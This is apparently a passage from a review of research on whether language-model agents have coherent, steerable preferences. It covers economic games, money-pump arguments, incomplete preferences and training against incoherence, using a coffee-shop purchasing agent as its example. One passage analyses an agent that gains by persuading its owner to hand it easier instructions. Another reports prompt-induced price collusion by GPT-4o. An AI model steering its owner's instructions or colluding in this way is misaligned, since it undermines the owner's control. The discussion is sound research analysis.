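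Cook and colleagues found larger shifts in the dictator game, in which one player decides how to divide a pot of money. In their version, if the other player refuses the offer, the first player keeps everything, so a selfish player offers nothing. Most of the ten open-weight models they tested tended to offer close to half, and the size of the pot made almost no difference. Gemma 3 consistently offered nothing.

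The researchers explain such offers by an aversion to inequality. If the player offers a share p of up to half the pot, the utility is

(1 − p) − g × (1 − 2p),

where g measures how much the player minds coming out ahead. This equals (1 − g) + (2g − 1) × p, so if g is above ½, each increase in the offer raises utility until the shares are equal. If g is below ½, the best offer is nothing. For eight of the nine models they could fit, g was between about 1.5 and 3.7. For Llama 4 Maverick it was 0.17, and a review of experiments with people puts it at about 0.42. Cook and colleagues conclude that the models' preferences in this game are consistent and that this utility function explains them well.

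In the paper, "consistent" means that offers don't depend on the size of the pot. Offers did depend on how the prompt framed the model's role. When the prompt addressed Mistral Small 3.1 directly as a participant, the model offered about 16% of the pot. When the prompt described Player A and Player B and then asked the model to be Player A, it offered about 44%. When the model only advised Player A, it recommended offering about 1%. For Mistral Small 3.2, the figures were 29%, 51% and 6%. An offer near zero implies a g below ½ and an offer near half implies a g above ½, so no single value of g fits both the model's advice and its play.

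One could reply that an adviser has a different job from a player. The two versions in which the model plays also differ slightly, because the other player in the direct version may be the user. A tendency to please the user should then have led to higher offers, but the Mistral models offered less.

Cook and colleagues also disguised the game as currency trading. A trader can offer a buyer a discount of p on a position. If the buyer accepts, the trader receives 1 − p of the position's value, and if the buyer refuses, the trader sells at full price. The trader's payoffs match those in the dictator game, but both Llama 4 models' offers fell to zero. Cook and colleagues think the disguise works partly because it keeps models from recalling research on the dictator game. If so, the generous offers in the original game may partly reflect what the models learned in training about how people play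 it. But a fair-minded person might also share a windfall with a stranger and see no reason to give a financial institution a discount, so the trading result is weaker evidence of unstable preferences than the change from "you" to "Player A".

The size of a change to a prompt poorly predicts its effect. Cook and colleagues asked models to imitate 60 fictional people, using detailed descriptions that covered their jobs, education and home towns. The choice of person explained about two thirds of the variation in Gemma 3's offers, but at most 6% in any other model they tested this way.

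A prompt can also change what a model prefers without making it much less coherent. Tak and colleagues had Qwen3-4B choose between a sure sum and a gamble. With thinking on and a neutral prompt, it took the gamble almost exactly when the gamble's expected value was higher. A prompt that induced fear made it refuse nearly every gamble, and one that induced anger made it accept some gambles that were worth less than the sure sum. Overall compliance with the axioms fell only modestly. The model's choices under the fear prompt were still fairly predictable, but someone who knew only its neutral choices would have predicted them incorrectly.

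An agent may also have to judge what its owner would prefer, and two questions about the same preference can yield conflicting answers. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked six models how much a person would pay for flights, apartments and hotels. If a model judges that the owner would pay $300 for a direct flight and $220 for one with a stop, it should also judge that $80 would compensate her for taking the slower flight. They found large and persistent inconsistencies of this kind. The questions were about someone else's preferences, so the answers don't reveal the models' own. But an agent that relies on such answers may choose differently depending on which question its developer chose.

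### What models say and what they choose

In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) compared what models do with how they describe their own priorities. They tested GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning effort, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four medical problems: heart disease, diabetes, fever and crying infants. In one conversation, the model estimated the probability p that a patient had the condition. In another, it diagnosed the condition, ruled it out or deferred the decision.

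Yamin and colleagues then looked for the penalties that best explained the decisions. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a false alarm, 4 for a missed case and 0.5 for deferring. If the condition has probability p, the expected penalty is 1 − p for diagnosing it and 4p for ruling it out. A model that minimises the expected penalty rules the condition out if p is below 0.125, diagnoses it if p is above 0.5, and otherwise defers. An observer can infer the ratios between the penalties from these two cut-offs, but not their absolute sizes, because doubling all three would leave every decision the same.

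Consistency here is the percentage of decisions that match the fitted costs and the stated probabilities. Yamin and colleagues report that the models were substantially but imperfectly consistent. However, a high percentage needs to be compared with a baseline, because a model that deferred in 90% of cases could score about 90% under a cost function that assigned almost no cost to deferring, even if its decisions did not depend on the patients.

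Yamin and colleagues also asked the models to state the costs they would use, both in general and for particular patients. All of the models struggled to describe the costs that explained their decisions. But a model might use a different probability when it decides from the one it reports in a separate conversation, in which case the fitted costs could be wrong and the model's own description right. The results didn't change significantly when the researchers asked for probabilities in other ways, which makes this explanation less likely.

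The fitted costs also described the models' later actions much better than the models' stated preferences did. The coffee shop's owner should therefore give little weight to her agent's claim that it puts punctuality first, and look at whether it pays more for punctual suppliers. The same caution applies to the rankings in *Utility Engineering*. A model that picks a fall in poverty over a horse is formally making a choice, but only between two sentences, and nothing happens as a result.

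### From short questions to long tasks

The experiments provide the least evidence on whether preferences measured on short questions carry over to an agent that works for hours or weeks. Cook and colleagues come closest to testing this, using a model of job search from economics. Each day, an unemployed worker receives a benefit and a new wage offer, and accepting an offer means earning that wage permanently. A consistent worker accepts every wage above a cut-off and rejects every wage below it. How much the worker discounts the future can be inferred from the cut-off, because an impatient worker accepts lower wages.

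Gemma 3 nearly always had a clear cut-off, while the smallest model, Mistral v0.3, accepted almost every offer. Nearly all the models sometimes accepted wages below the unemployment benefit, which no degree of impatience can justify. The estimated daily discount factors averaged between 0.2 and 0.8, depending on the model and the prompt. At 0.8, income ten days away is worth about a tenth as much as income today. Mistral Small 3.1's factor was about 0.18 when the prompt described selling a financial asset and about 0.64 when it described a job search. For most models, the estimates also varied widely under a single prompt.

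Calling these models impatient may be a mistake. The job-search prompt included an instruction to maximise lifetime income and the daily chance of dying, which together determine how much the future should count. A model that accepted a low wage may therefore have miscalculated. Fitting a discount factor treats such errors as a preference. Armstrong and Mindermann identified this ambiguity between preferences and mistakes.

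Cook and colleagues conclude that preferences become less coherent as tasks become more complex. Their comparison of a dictator game with a job search is suggestive, but the game measured generosity and the job search measured patience, so the experiment doesn't show that the same preference became less coherent on a harder task. Each job-search question also gave a single wage offer and asked for a single decision, so no model had to carry out a search in which its earlier decisions affected later ones.

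The table lists each study's main tests. A dash means that none of them addresses the property.

| Study | Choices under one prompt | Rewording | Words against choices | Long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Utility Engineering* | Cycles; fit of a utility function | Versions of the same comparison | – | – |
| Buchanan and Foster | Six tests on portfolios | Order of options; two other prompts | – | – |
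| Tak and colleagues | Axioms of expected utility | Emotional prompts | – | – |
| Cook and colleagues | Effect of pot size; cut-off wages | Perspective; disguised games | – | Single steps of a job search |
| Yamin and colleagues | Share of decisions that fitted costs explain | Other ways to ask for probabilities | Stated costs against fitted costs | – |
| Ford and colleagues | Fit of a utility function to judgments | Two ways to ask for one valuation | – | – |

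To test the last property directly, researchers could fit a utility function to a model's answers about suppliers, give the same model a budget and a month of purchases to make, and count how many of its orders the function predicts. Allouah and colleagues measured preferences inside a mock shop, so they didn't need preferences to transfer from one setting to another and didn't test whether they do. Most of the models in these experiments are small or date from 2025 or earlier. The trend in *Utility Engineering* gives some reason to expect newer and larger models to have more coherent rankings, but it is weaker evidence that they will ignore an option's position or describe themselves accurately.

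### Preferences for a given prompt

Bergemann and colleagues' reply to the evidence on wording is that their results hold for a given prompt. On this view, Ministral has one utility function when the portfolios are described in sentences and another when they are shown in a table, which is no more inconsistent than buying an umbrella only when it rains. The reply works well for cases like the frightened Qwen model, whose choices under each prompt were fairly orderly. It also suits a designer who writes the prompt and can keep it fixed.

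If each prompt has its own utility function, choices under one prompt no longer predict choices under another. A prompt with ten features that can each take two forms, such as the order of the options or the use of "you", has 1,024 combinations, and each could have its own utility function. Prediction would still be manageable if each feature changed the logits by a constant amount, because ten more numbers would then cover every combination. But even position, perhaps the simplest feature, doesn't have a constant effect in every model. Buchanan and Foster estimated that in Qwen 3 8B, being listed first added 0.30 to an option's logit on one set of portfolio pairs and subtracted 0.97 on randomly drawn pairs.

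A designer can still predict some choices by checking which ones hold across all the prompts tested. Ministral's β ranged from about 0.0043 to 0.0114, so its choice between the portfolios with returns of 6% and 12% depends on the prompt. But if one portfolio has a return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and the other has a return of 12% and a standard deviation of 20%, the safer one is better only if β is above about 0.0167. Ministral should therefore favour the riskier one under all three prompts. The theory of Bergemann and colleagues already allows the designer to be uncertain about the agent's preferences, and sensitivity to prompts could count as part of that uncertainty. The designer can predict fewer choices when the range of β is wider, and an untested prompt may produce a β outside the range.

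Incentives raise a more serious difficulty, because an agent usually learns about a penalty from its prompt. If each prompt has its own utility function, announcing a penalty for late cups may change the agent's preferences as well as its payoffs. To predict the effect, the owner has to assume that the agent still values price and punctuality as it did before, and the conditional reading gives no reason to assume this.

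In a long task, the prompt also changes with every step. Each quote, web page and delivery notice adds to the text the agent reads, so it may never make two choices under the same prompt. To predict the agent's choices, the owner must therefore decide which differences between prompts to ignore. She can keep her own request word for word the same, but she can't control the wording of the quotes, which Cedar and Birch write.

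## Preferences as a standard of coherent choice

If the coffee shop's agent changes its order because Cedar reworded a quote, an economist who treats preferences as a summary of choices can only record the change. On the normative reading, the change is a fault, and capable agents should have fewer faults of this kind. This "should" could express a claim that rational agents ought to have coherent preferences, a forecast that competition will push AI systems towards coherence whether or not rationality requires it, or a recommendation that developers train models to be coherent. A person can accept one of these and reject the others. For example, someone may think rational agents ought to be coherent but doubt that competition will make AI systems coherent.

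### A money pump

Suppose the agent compares three cup contracts, A, B and C, on price, punctuality and print quality. Between any two contracts, it prefers the one that is better on at least two of these criteria. From best to worst, the contracts rank A, B, C on price, B, C, A on punctuality, and C, A, B on print quality. The agent therefore prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay 1 dollar for any swap it prefers. It starts with A. A trader offers it C for A, then B for C, then A for B, and it accepts each time. It now holds A again and is 3 dollars poorer, and each further round will cost it another 3 dollars.

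In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), Gustafsson uses sequences like this to defend the four axioms of expected utility theory as requirements of rationality. He tries to show that an otherwise rational agent that violates any one of them would, in some possible situation, pay for something it could have kept for free. For the continuity axiom, he finds only something close to a money pump.

The agent must also know all the offers in advance, because losing money to a better-informed trader needn't be irrational. The simple version of the pump fails under this condition. An agent that knows the sequence can predict that, if it accepted B, it would then pay to swap B for A. It prefers C to A, so it refuses B and keeps C after the first swap.

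In *Money-Pump Arguments*, the pump that works against agents with foresight takes the payment at the first offer. The agent holds A, and the trader makes up to three offers, stopping if the agent accepts one. He first offers to leave the agent alone for 1 dollar, then to swap A for B at no charge, then to swap A for C at no charge. The agent works backwards from the last offer, which it would accept because it prefers C to A. The middle offer is therefore a choice between B and C, and it would take B. That makes the first offer a choice between B and keeping A for a dollar, and it prefers to pay the dollar, although it could have kept A for nothing by refusing all three offers.

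The argument relies on several premises. The agent's preferences stay the same throughout, and if it prefers one option to another, it would pay some amount, perhaps tiny, to get the one it prefers. It can't treat "A, when I could have had it for free" as a different outcome from A, since relabelling of this kind would make any behaviour consistent. Finally, its choice at each point should depend only on what it can still get, which Gustafsson calls decision-tree separability.

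The Dutch book argument is the corresponding argument for beliefs. Suppose the agent gives Cedar's next delivery a 0.8 chance of being punctual and a 0.3 chance of being late. It will therefore pay 80 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the delivery is punctual, and 30 cents for one that pays a dollar if it is late. Both tickets together cost 1.10 dollars and exactly one will pay out, so the agent loses 10 cents whatever happens. Bruno de Finetti proved that a bettor can guarantee a profit in this way if and only if the agent's probabilities break the laws of probability. This result constrains only the agent's beliefs, not its preferences.

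### Options the agent can't compare

Few people defend cyclic preferences. Completeness, the axiom that an agent can compare any two options, is easier to doubt. Suppose the shop has some money left at the end of the year, and the agent can spend it on a first-aid course for the staff or a new sign. It prefers neither. If it were indifferent, making the course 10 dollars more expensive would make it prefer the sign. If it still prefers neither after the price increase, it has a preferential gap.

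No utility function can represent an agent that prefers the course at the old price to the course at the new price but has no preference between the sign and either version of the course. The function would have to give the sign the same utility as both versions while giving the two versions different utilities, which is impossible. *Why Not Subagents?* makes this point with pizza toppings.

An agent with a gap can lose money. It might swap A for B, then B for A minus 10 dollars, without acting against any preference. But its preferences don't force it to make the second swap, so the trader may end up with nothing. Gustafsson concludes that the mistake is the first swap, which risks a loss and can't lead to anything the agent prefers to A. He then constructs a sequence that exploits this caution. The agent holds A, and the trader makes up to four offers, stopping when the agent accepts one:

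1. Pay 10 dollars and keep A.
2. Pay 20 dollars and keep A.
3. Swap A for B.
4. Swap A for B and pay 10 dollars.

At the fourth offer, the agent might accept or refuse. At the third, refusing could leave it with B minus 10 dollars and can't lead to anything it prefers to B, so it takes B. At the second, it is therefore choosing between B and A minus 20 dollars, and might choose either. At the first, refusing could leave it with A minus 20 dollars and can't lead to anything it prefers to A minus 10 dollars, so it pays 10 dollars to keep what it already had.

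Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, points out that the agent can escape by never choosing an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. If it reaches the fourth offer, it has already turned down B for free, so it won't take B for 10 dollars. It also won't pay 20 dollars for A after refusing to pay 10. The agent can therefore safely refuse the first offer, and it ends up with A or B at no cost. Thornley shows that this policy never requires an agent to act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows the offers in advance, and it can reason backwards.

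He disputes a common belief in AI safety that certain theorems show an agent must maximise expected utility or else choose strategies that are worse, by its own preferences, than others it could have chosen. He finds that none of the theorems people cite shows this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem derives a utility function from the axioms and isn't about such strategies. The complete class theorem is about them, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. Gustafsson's arguments for the other axioms also depend on completeness, so they lose their support if the argument for completeness fails.

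A critic in the comments on Thornley's post replied with a small theorem that if an agent puts a price on every possible swap and cannot be money-pumped, its preferences contain no cycles. Thornley accepts the theorem, but it rules out only cycles. The critic also acknowledges that requiring a price for every swap already assumes completeness.

Gustafsson would reply that the policy violates decision-tree separability. B at no charge is no longer available at the fourth offer, so the earlier refusal of it should be irrelevant, like any sunk cost. This may be right about rationality, but Thornley is asking what advanced AI systems will do, and a system has good reason to remember its refusals if doing so lets it keep its money. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, go further and think that policies like this one cast doubt on separability itself.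 They also cite a formal version of the idea from Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), in which the agent chooses among whole plans so that it neither accepts a sure loss nor passes up a sure gain.

An agent with incomplete preferences can also miss out on gains. Suppose it has a mushroom pizza, prefers pepperoni to mushroom, and can't compare anchovy with either. If it refuses every swap that isn't a clear improvement, it will never trade mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni, even though it would end up with a pizza it prefers. *Why Not Subagents?* concludes that agents with incomplete preferences will tend to make commitments or modify themselves in ways that complete those preferences.

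In the comments on *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley replies that an agent that plans ahead would make both swaps. John Wentworth, defending the post, objects that real agents seldom know which trades will be available. Thornley answers that the agent can attach probabilities to future trades. If there is a 50% chance that someone will later offer pepperoni for anchovy, accepting anchovy is a lottery that the agent can compare with keeping the mushroom pizza.

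Another commenter points out that the policy gradually creates preferences, because each refusal restricts later choices. Thornley agrees, but says that an agent may never face enough choices to complete the process. He also concedes that an agent with a gap between A and B seems to have no reason to protect it, since a new preference between them wouldn't lead to any choice that the agent currently dislikes. An agent with incomplete preferences therefore doesn't necessarily lose money, but its preferences may not stay incomplete.

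### The case against expected utility as a norm for AI

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that complying with the axioms may not be worth the effort. For many utility functions, no agent can compute the coherent choices in a reasonable time. Suppose the shop's agent must decide which of 30 products to stock. There are more than a billion combinations, and if the value of each product depends on the others, the agent can't judge each product separately. It could approximate the best choice and sometimes contradict itself, or it could follow a simple rule, such as stocking the ten cheapest products. Its choices would then be coherent but might be bad for the shop.

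Another objection is that expected utility theory doesn't tell anyone which preferences to have. It describes how to pursue any ends, but leaves out the values and reasons that people's preferences derive from. A shop owner may not have decided whether better pay for her staff matters more than lower prices for her customers. An agent with complete preferences has to rank the two anyway, and will reliably push the shop towards one of them.

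Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose tools that are coherent within a task but not across tasks. This resembles the idea that a language model has one utility function per prompt, but it requires an extra condition. Suppose the agent earns a reward for each task and maximises the total

U = R(s₁, c₁) + R(s₂, c₂) + … + R(s_T, c_T),

where sₜ is the state of the world at step t and cₜ is the instruction then in force. If it can expect 10 from an easy milk order and 4 from a difficult cup order, it gains 6 by persuading the owner to ask for milk. Its preferences differ between instructions, but they are still complete, and they include a preference about which instructions it receives.

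To remove that incentive, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would give the agent complete preferences among outcomes under the same sequence of instructions, but no preferences between outcomes under different sequences. The agent would then follow whichever instructions it received as well as it could, and would have no reliable tendency to influence the owner's choice of instructions. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to build such an agent at scale. If it can be built, its incomplete preferences would be a safety feature, and developers would be making a mistake if they trained them away.

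### Would competition remove incoherent agents?

Bergemann and colleagues base their forecast on economic pressure. Spelled out, the argument is that incoherent agents lose resources to others, and owners and developers replace or retrain the losers, so the agents still in use will be coherent. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defends the related view that coherence arguments imply pressure on AI systems to consistently do whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. Such pressure does not guarantee this behaviour, because other pressures may oppose it.

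An incoherent agent loses money through a pump only if someone finds the incoherence and offers the right trades. Researchers can already do this with language models. Andrews cites Chadwick and colleagues, who constructed Dutch books and money pumps from models' inconsistent answers. However, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention an argument by the economists David Laibson and Leeat Yariv that competitive markets protect people with incoherent preferences by eliminating traders who profit from money pumps. If one trader charges the shop's agent a dollar for each swap, a rival can charge 50 cents, and another 10. The agent keeps trading in circles but loses very little. Its owner can reduce the loss further by limiting its spending or requiring her approval for each purchase.

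Markets also select for things other than coherence. Suppose two agents start with 100 dollars each and bet against each other on whether Cedar's deliveries will be punctual, as 90% of them are. One believes the chance is 0.9 and the other 0.6. Before each delivery, both agents divide all their money between "punctual" and "late" in proportion to their beliefs, and the winning bets share the pot. A punctual delivery multiplies the ratio of the accurate agent's money to its rival's by 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, and a late one multiplies it by 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. After nine punctual deliveries and one late one, the accurate agent has

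1.5⁹ × 0.25 ≈ 9.6

times as much money as its rival.

Both agents are coherent, because each maximises the expected logarithm of its wealth if it takes the odds as given. The market has favoured the agent with accurate beliefs, but accuracy isn't always enough. If that agent's owner withdrew 30% of its money after each delivery, it would finish with only about a quarter as much as its rival. An agent with accurate beliefs that maximised its expected money would do worse still. It would bet everything on "punctual" whenever the odds were good, and the first late delivery would ruin it. Its chance of surviving 50 such bets is 0.9⁵⁰, or about half of 1%, although its preferences are coherent.

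The argument also depends on owners and developers responding to the losses that incoherence causes. The shop's owner bears the loss, but only the developer can retrain the model, so the owner has to notice the problem and complain or switch to another product. But she will probably look at total results. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol lost money to fraud in Fan and colleagues' simulated shops but still earned the most, so an owner who chose by profit would keep it.

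Developers also reward answers that human evaluators like, and they want products that sell. According to Bergemann and colleagues, it is standard practice for AI companies to use evaluations to decide how widely to deploy a model. A model that followed instructions well and passed its safety tests could sell well even if traders could occasionally pump it for 3 dollars. Selecting for obedience may even make a model less coherent across prompts, because a model that serves both a thrifty owner and an extravagant one has to choose differently for each.

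Even if selection against exploitable agents were strong, it might not produce complete preferences. In *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, one speaker says that competition explains why systems that control valuable resources are hard to money-pump, but that nothing similar stops their preferences from depending on the path they took. For example, an agent that stays with whichever supplier it used first can't be money-pumped, because it never switches. The other speaker answers that an optimising system would avoid such preferences because they make it pass up gains. This seems right about gains that the agent or its developer can see, but an owner is less likely to notice a missed bargain than a loss of money.

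The pressure could also come from training. Wentworth suggests that training might act like a far-sighted designer that chooses preferences for a short-sighted agent. Thornley tests this idea with a small calculation. An agent has to choose between A and B and has no preference. It is equally likely that choosing B would have let it trade up to an improved A, or that choosing A would have let it trade up to an improved B, but the agent doesn't foresee either upgrade. If it chooses A with probability p, it misses an upgrade with probability

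0.5 × p + 0.5 × (1 − p) = 0.5.

Giving the agent a firm preference changes p but not the result. But if the improved A is available 60% of the time and the improved B 40%, training the agent to always choose B cuts the probability of a missed upgrade to 0.4. So training the agent to fill the gap helps only if some opportunities are more common than others. In real markets they usually are, which makes this route to coherence more plausible than one in which traders bankrupt incoherent agents.

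Some evidence suggests that training a model to be useful also makes it more coherent, at least in its beliefs. Andrews reports that Chandak and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to improve a model's forecasts and found fewer exploitable inconsistencies among them, although they hadn't trained it for consistency. Real outcomes obey the laws of probability, so a model that learns to predict them well has to get closer to obeying those laws too, whereas preferences have no such outside standard.

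### Training against incoherence

A developer who wants coherence could instead train for it directly. Andrews proposes inventing choice problems, putting them to the model, and computing a penalty from its answers. The penalty measures only how far the answers conflict with one another, so nobody has to label the right ones. The developer could use the penalty as a test score or include it in training, and a second model could search for problems on which the first does badly.

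For probabilities, the penalty is the largest profit that a bettor could guarantee per dollar staked. Let pᵢ be the probability that the model gives to event i, and bᵢ the bettor's stake on it, with a negative stake for a bet against the event. The sizes of the stakes add up to at most 1. The bettor's profit is

Σᵢ bᵢ (Iᵢ − pᵢ),

where Iᵢ is 1 if event i happens and 0 if it doesn't. The penalty is the worst-case profit under the best choice of stakes. For the agent that gave probabilities of 0.8 to a punctual delivery and 0.3 to a late one, the best plan is to stake 50 cents against each. If the delivery is punctual, the bettor loses 10 cents on one bet and gains 15 on the other. If it is late, the bettor gains 40 and loses 35. The profit is 5 cents either way, so the penalty is 0.05. By de Finetti's theorem, the penalty is zero exactly when the answers fit some consistent assignment of probabilities.

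Afriat's theorem serves the same purpose for purchases. The penalty is 1 minus the efficiency index, or 0.2 for the first pair of milk purchases. Andrews adds a penalty for beliefs and preferences together, based on Echenique and Saito's test with tickets. Suppose the agent whose ticket purchases fitted no single belief had bought 8 punctual tickets and 4 late ones, then 4 punctual and 8 late. The measure shrinks the larger holding in each comparison until the contradiction disappears. Here each holding of 8 has to shrink to 4, so the penalty is 0.5.

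Andrews warns that a model with no penalty could still have terrible beliefs and a terrible objective. Despite Cedar's good record, a model could always give Cedar a 1% chance of being punctual and a 99% chance of being late, and still avoid every Dutch book. An agent that always split its milk budget evenly would also score perfectly. That rule is easy to learn, so training on the penalty alone might teach a model to ignore what customers want. Andrews therefore intends the penalties to supplement other training signals.

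The axioms of full expected utility theory rule out a dislike of unknown risks, but that dislike might be sensible when an agent is considering a supplier with no track record. Andrews suggests that developers could use weaker axioms that permit such caution.

A penalty based on purchases could also remove preferential gaps that someone wanted to keep. An agent that can't compare a mostly dairy basket with a mostly oat one could have made the inconsistent milk purchases without acting against any preference. Thornley's policy would prevent the inconsistent purchase on Tuesday if the agent remembered what it had turned down on Monday. But if the developer presents each problem in a fresh session, the model can't remember, and the penalty pushes it to rank the baskets. A developer who followed Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would need to apply the penalty only within tasks, not to comparisons between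 sequences of tasks.

### How much coherence a designer can expect

The case for expecting coherence is strongest where an agent makes the same kind of decision many times, someone measures the losses, and the developer can train on the results. Estimating the probability of late delivery and trading off price against quantity meet these conditions, so a designer may reasonably expect future purchasing agents to have fewer preference cycles and fewer exploitable probability estimates in these areas. The case is weaker for rare choices and comparisons between different kinds of value, because they provide much less feedback.

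A designer still cannot assume that a model on sale today is coherent. Andrews reports that Paleka and colleagues found substantial inconsistencies in forecasts, even from models that reasoned at length. He also cites Wen's finding that giving models expert roles, such as economist, made their purchases less consistent. He regards the evidence that coherence emerges in larger models as contested, because a later stress test by Ajayi and colleagues (2026) still found considerable incoherence. Anyone who plans to give an agent a role should therefore test it in that role.

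More coherence also wouldn't necessarily make an agent easier to steer. If the shop's agent now responds to its owner's point deductions for late cups only on some days, better training could equally make it respond to them every day or never.

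## Whether models respond to incentives, and what it is that responds

Suppose the coffee shop's agent orders from Birch more often after the shop's owner starts deducting points for late cups. The agent may want to keep its points, it may have taken the deductions as a hint about what the owner wants, or Cedar may have raised its price that week. A useful definition of responding to an incentive has to distinguish these cases.

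Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, propose that agents are systems that would adopt a different policy if their actions influenced the world differently. A policy is a rule for what to do in each situation. A rock may happen to be the right size to block a pipe, but it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit counts as an agent under this definition, because it would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive.

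Their simplest worked example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. There is cheese in the right square with probability 0.9 and otherwise in the left one. If the mouse goes right, it finds the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7,

and if it goes left, with probability 0.3. If someone moves the cheese so that it is on the right only 10% of the time, these two figures swap, and a mouse that knows this goes left.

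The mouse has to know about the change, perhaps because it has played many times. The change also has to be big enough to make the other action better. If the chance of cheese on the right fell only to 0.6, going right would still succeed 55% of the time, and a mouse that kept going right would be no less of an agent. Similarly, the shop's agent had no reason to leave Cedar unless a late-delivery penalty exceeded 400 points, so an agent that ignored a 100-point penalty might still care about points.

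### What adapts, training or the finished model

If someone rewired a heater so that it cooled the room, an installed thermostat would still switch it on whenever the room got cold, so the thermostat alone isn't an agent by the definition above. The thermostat together with its design process is an agent, because its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring. Kenton and colleagues say the same about most systems trained by reinforcement learning. Training in a changed environment would produce a different policy, but the finished policy generally wouldn't adapt, because its weights are fixed.

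A language model's weights are fixed during deployment, but the model can still respond differently to prompts that describe different consequences. If the owner writes that a late delivery now loses the agent 500 points and the agent switches from Cedar to Birch, the finished model has adapted. If it would switch only after the developer retrained it on tasks with such penalties, the training process does the adapting. An incentive introduced during deployment works only if the finished model can adapt. It also works through what the model reads, so a penalty that the owner announces but never enforces might work as well as a real one. A real penalty that she never mentions won't work unless the agent can see a record of past deductions.

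Even a clear change in behaviour may not reveal an agent's goal. To distinguish a goal from a means to it, Kenton and colleagues cut the link between the two and see whether the agent's behaviour changes. Suppose the owner approves orders only if the agent has enough points. If she announces that points no longer affect approval and the agent then ignores them, it was pursuing approval. But an observer who had left approval out of the analysis would have concluded that points were the goal.

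The owner can attach three kinds of consequence to a finished model's actions:

- **Task payoffs** make the consequence the point of the task, as when she tells the agent to earn as many points as it can.
- **Outside consequences** help or hinder a goal the agent already has. For example, she could cut its purchasing budget after every late delivery.
- **Offers to the model** promise or threaten something that is supposed to matter to the model itself, such as money to spend as it likes, or deletion.

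### Points in economic games

In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on three games in which players earn points, each with six sets of payoffs. They ran 50 sessions and compared the results with those of 112 people in an earlier experiment.

One of the games was a prisoner's dilemma in which the second player sees the first player's move. In the harsh version, both players get 45 points if they cooperate and 15 if they defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 90 and leaves the other with 10. In the mild version, these payoffs are 75, 30, 80 and 20. If the first player cooperates, the second therefore gains 45 points by defecting in the harsh version, but only 5 in the mild one. People returned cooperation 15% of the time in the harsh version and 50% in the mild one. GPT-4o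 returned it 90% and 98% of the time.

This comparison is a poor test of whether GPT-4o responds to payoffs. Its choices barely change between the two versions, but a player who wanted only points wouldn't change its choice either, because defecting earns the second player more in both.

The first player's move is a better test, because the best choice depends on what the other player will do. Lu and colleagues asked GPT-4o about this too. In the harsh version, it gave an average probability of 0.63 that the other player would return cooperation, and 0.32 that the other player would cooperate even after a defection. By these beliefs, cooperating earns

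0.63 × 45 + 0.37 × 10 ≈ 32 points,

and defecting earns 0.32 × 90 + 0.68 × 15 = 39. In the mild version, GPT-4o's beliefs imply about 57 points for cooperating and 47 for defecting. A player with these beliefs who wanted points would defect in the harsh version and cooperate in the mild one. GPT-4o cooperated in 94% and 98% of sessions. People's rate of cooperation rose from 18% to 43%.

GPT-4o may not have worked any of this out. The researchers limited its answers to 20 characters and discarded those that began with reasoning. It may also have been following a fixed rule to cooperate when possible, as Lu and colleagues suggest. Another possibility is that it strongly dislikes coming out ahead. They fitted a utility function to its choices in which each point of advantage over the other player costs it 0.61 points, compared with 0.24 for people. Ignoring some smaller terms, a second player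 with this utility function gets 45 in the harsh version for returning cooperation and

90 − 0.61 × 80 ≈ 41

for defecting. It would defect if the payoff for doing so rose above about 100, but no payoff in the experiment was higher than 90. A version that offered 200 points would help to distinguish the two explanations, because a model with a fixed rule would still cooperate.

GPT-4o clearly did react to the payoffs in one case, the ultimatum game. A player in this game who receives an unequal offer can reject it, which leaves both players with 10 points. GPT-4o accepted 96% of the time when the offer gave it 20 points and the other player 80, but only 54% of the time when the split was 15 and 85. By Kenton and colleagues' definition, this is a response to the effects of its actions, so Lu and colleagues' conclusion that GPT-4o is largely insensitive to payoffs is a little too broad. But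 a designer who assumed that GPT-4o wanted points would have predicted the wrong response, because rejecting the 15-point offer left it with 5 fewer points.

Describing the agent as purely self-interested in the prompt didn't make GPT-4o act that way. It still cooperated at high rates, and its choices didn't come to depend on the payoffs as self-interest implies. In a separate pricing game, however, the prompt had a large effect. GPT-4o set prices near the monopoly level when the wording encouraged collusion and only modestly above the competitive level when it emphasised competition. This difference was larger than in either of two versions that the researchers had fine-tuned on worked solutions to the prisoner's dilemma. The version fine-tuned to be self-interested set competitive prices under the competitive prompt, so some of its adaptation came from training.

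Two reasoning models, o3-mini and o4-mini, came much closer to maximising points. They almost never cooperated, except by accepting unequal offers in the ultimatum game, where accepting earns more than rejecting. Lu and colleagues call this behaviour incentive-sensitive. The accepted offers are some evidence for that, since a simply uncooperative model might have rejected them. But in all six versions of the prisoner's dilemma, the second player earns more by defecting, so a model with a habit of defecting would behave the same as one that responds to the payoffs. Reversing the payoffs so that returning cooperation earns more would distinguish the two.

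### Consequences for a task the agent already has

A fine works on a firm by taking away money the firm needs for its existing goals. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that legal penalties can work on AI agents in the same way. An agent that pursues a goal switches methods when one is blocked or becomes less effective, for example by moving its processing to the cloud if the local hardware is slow. A competent agent should likewise avoid penalized methods, as long as the penalty hinders its goal and the agent finds out about it. The argument doesn't require the agent to be conscious or trained to respect the law.

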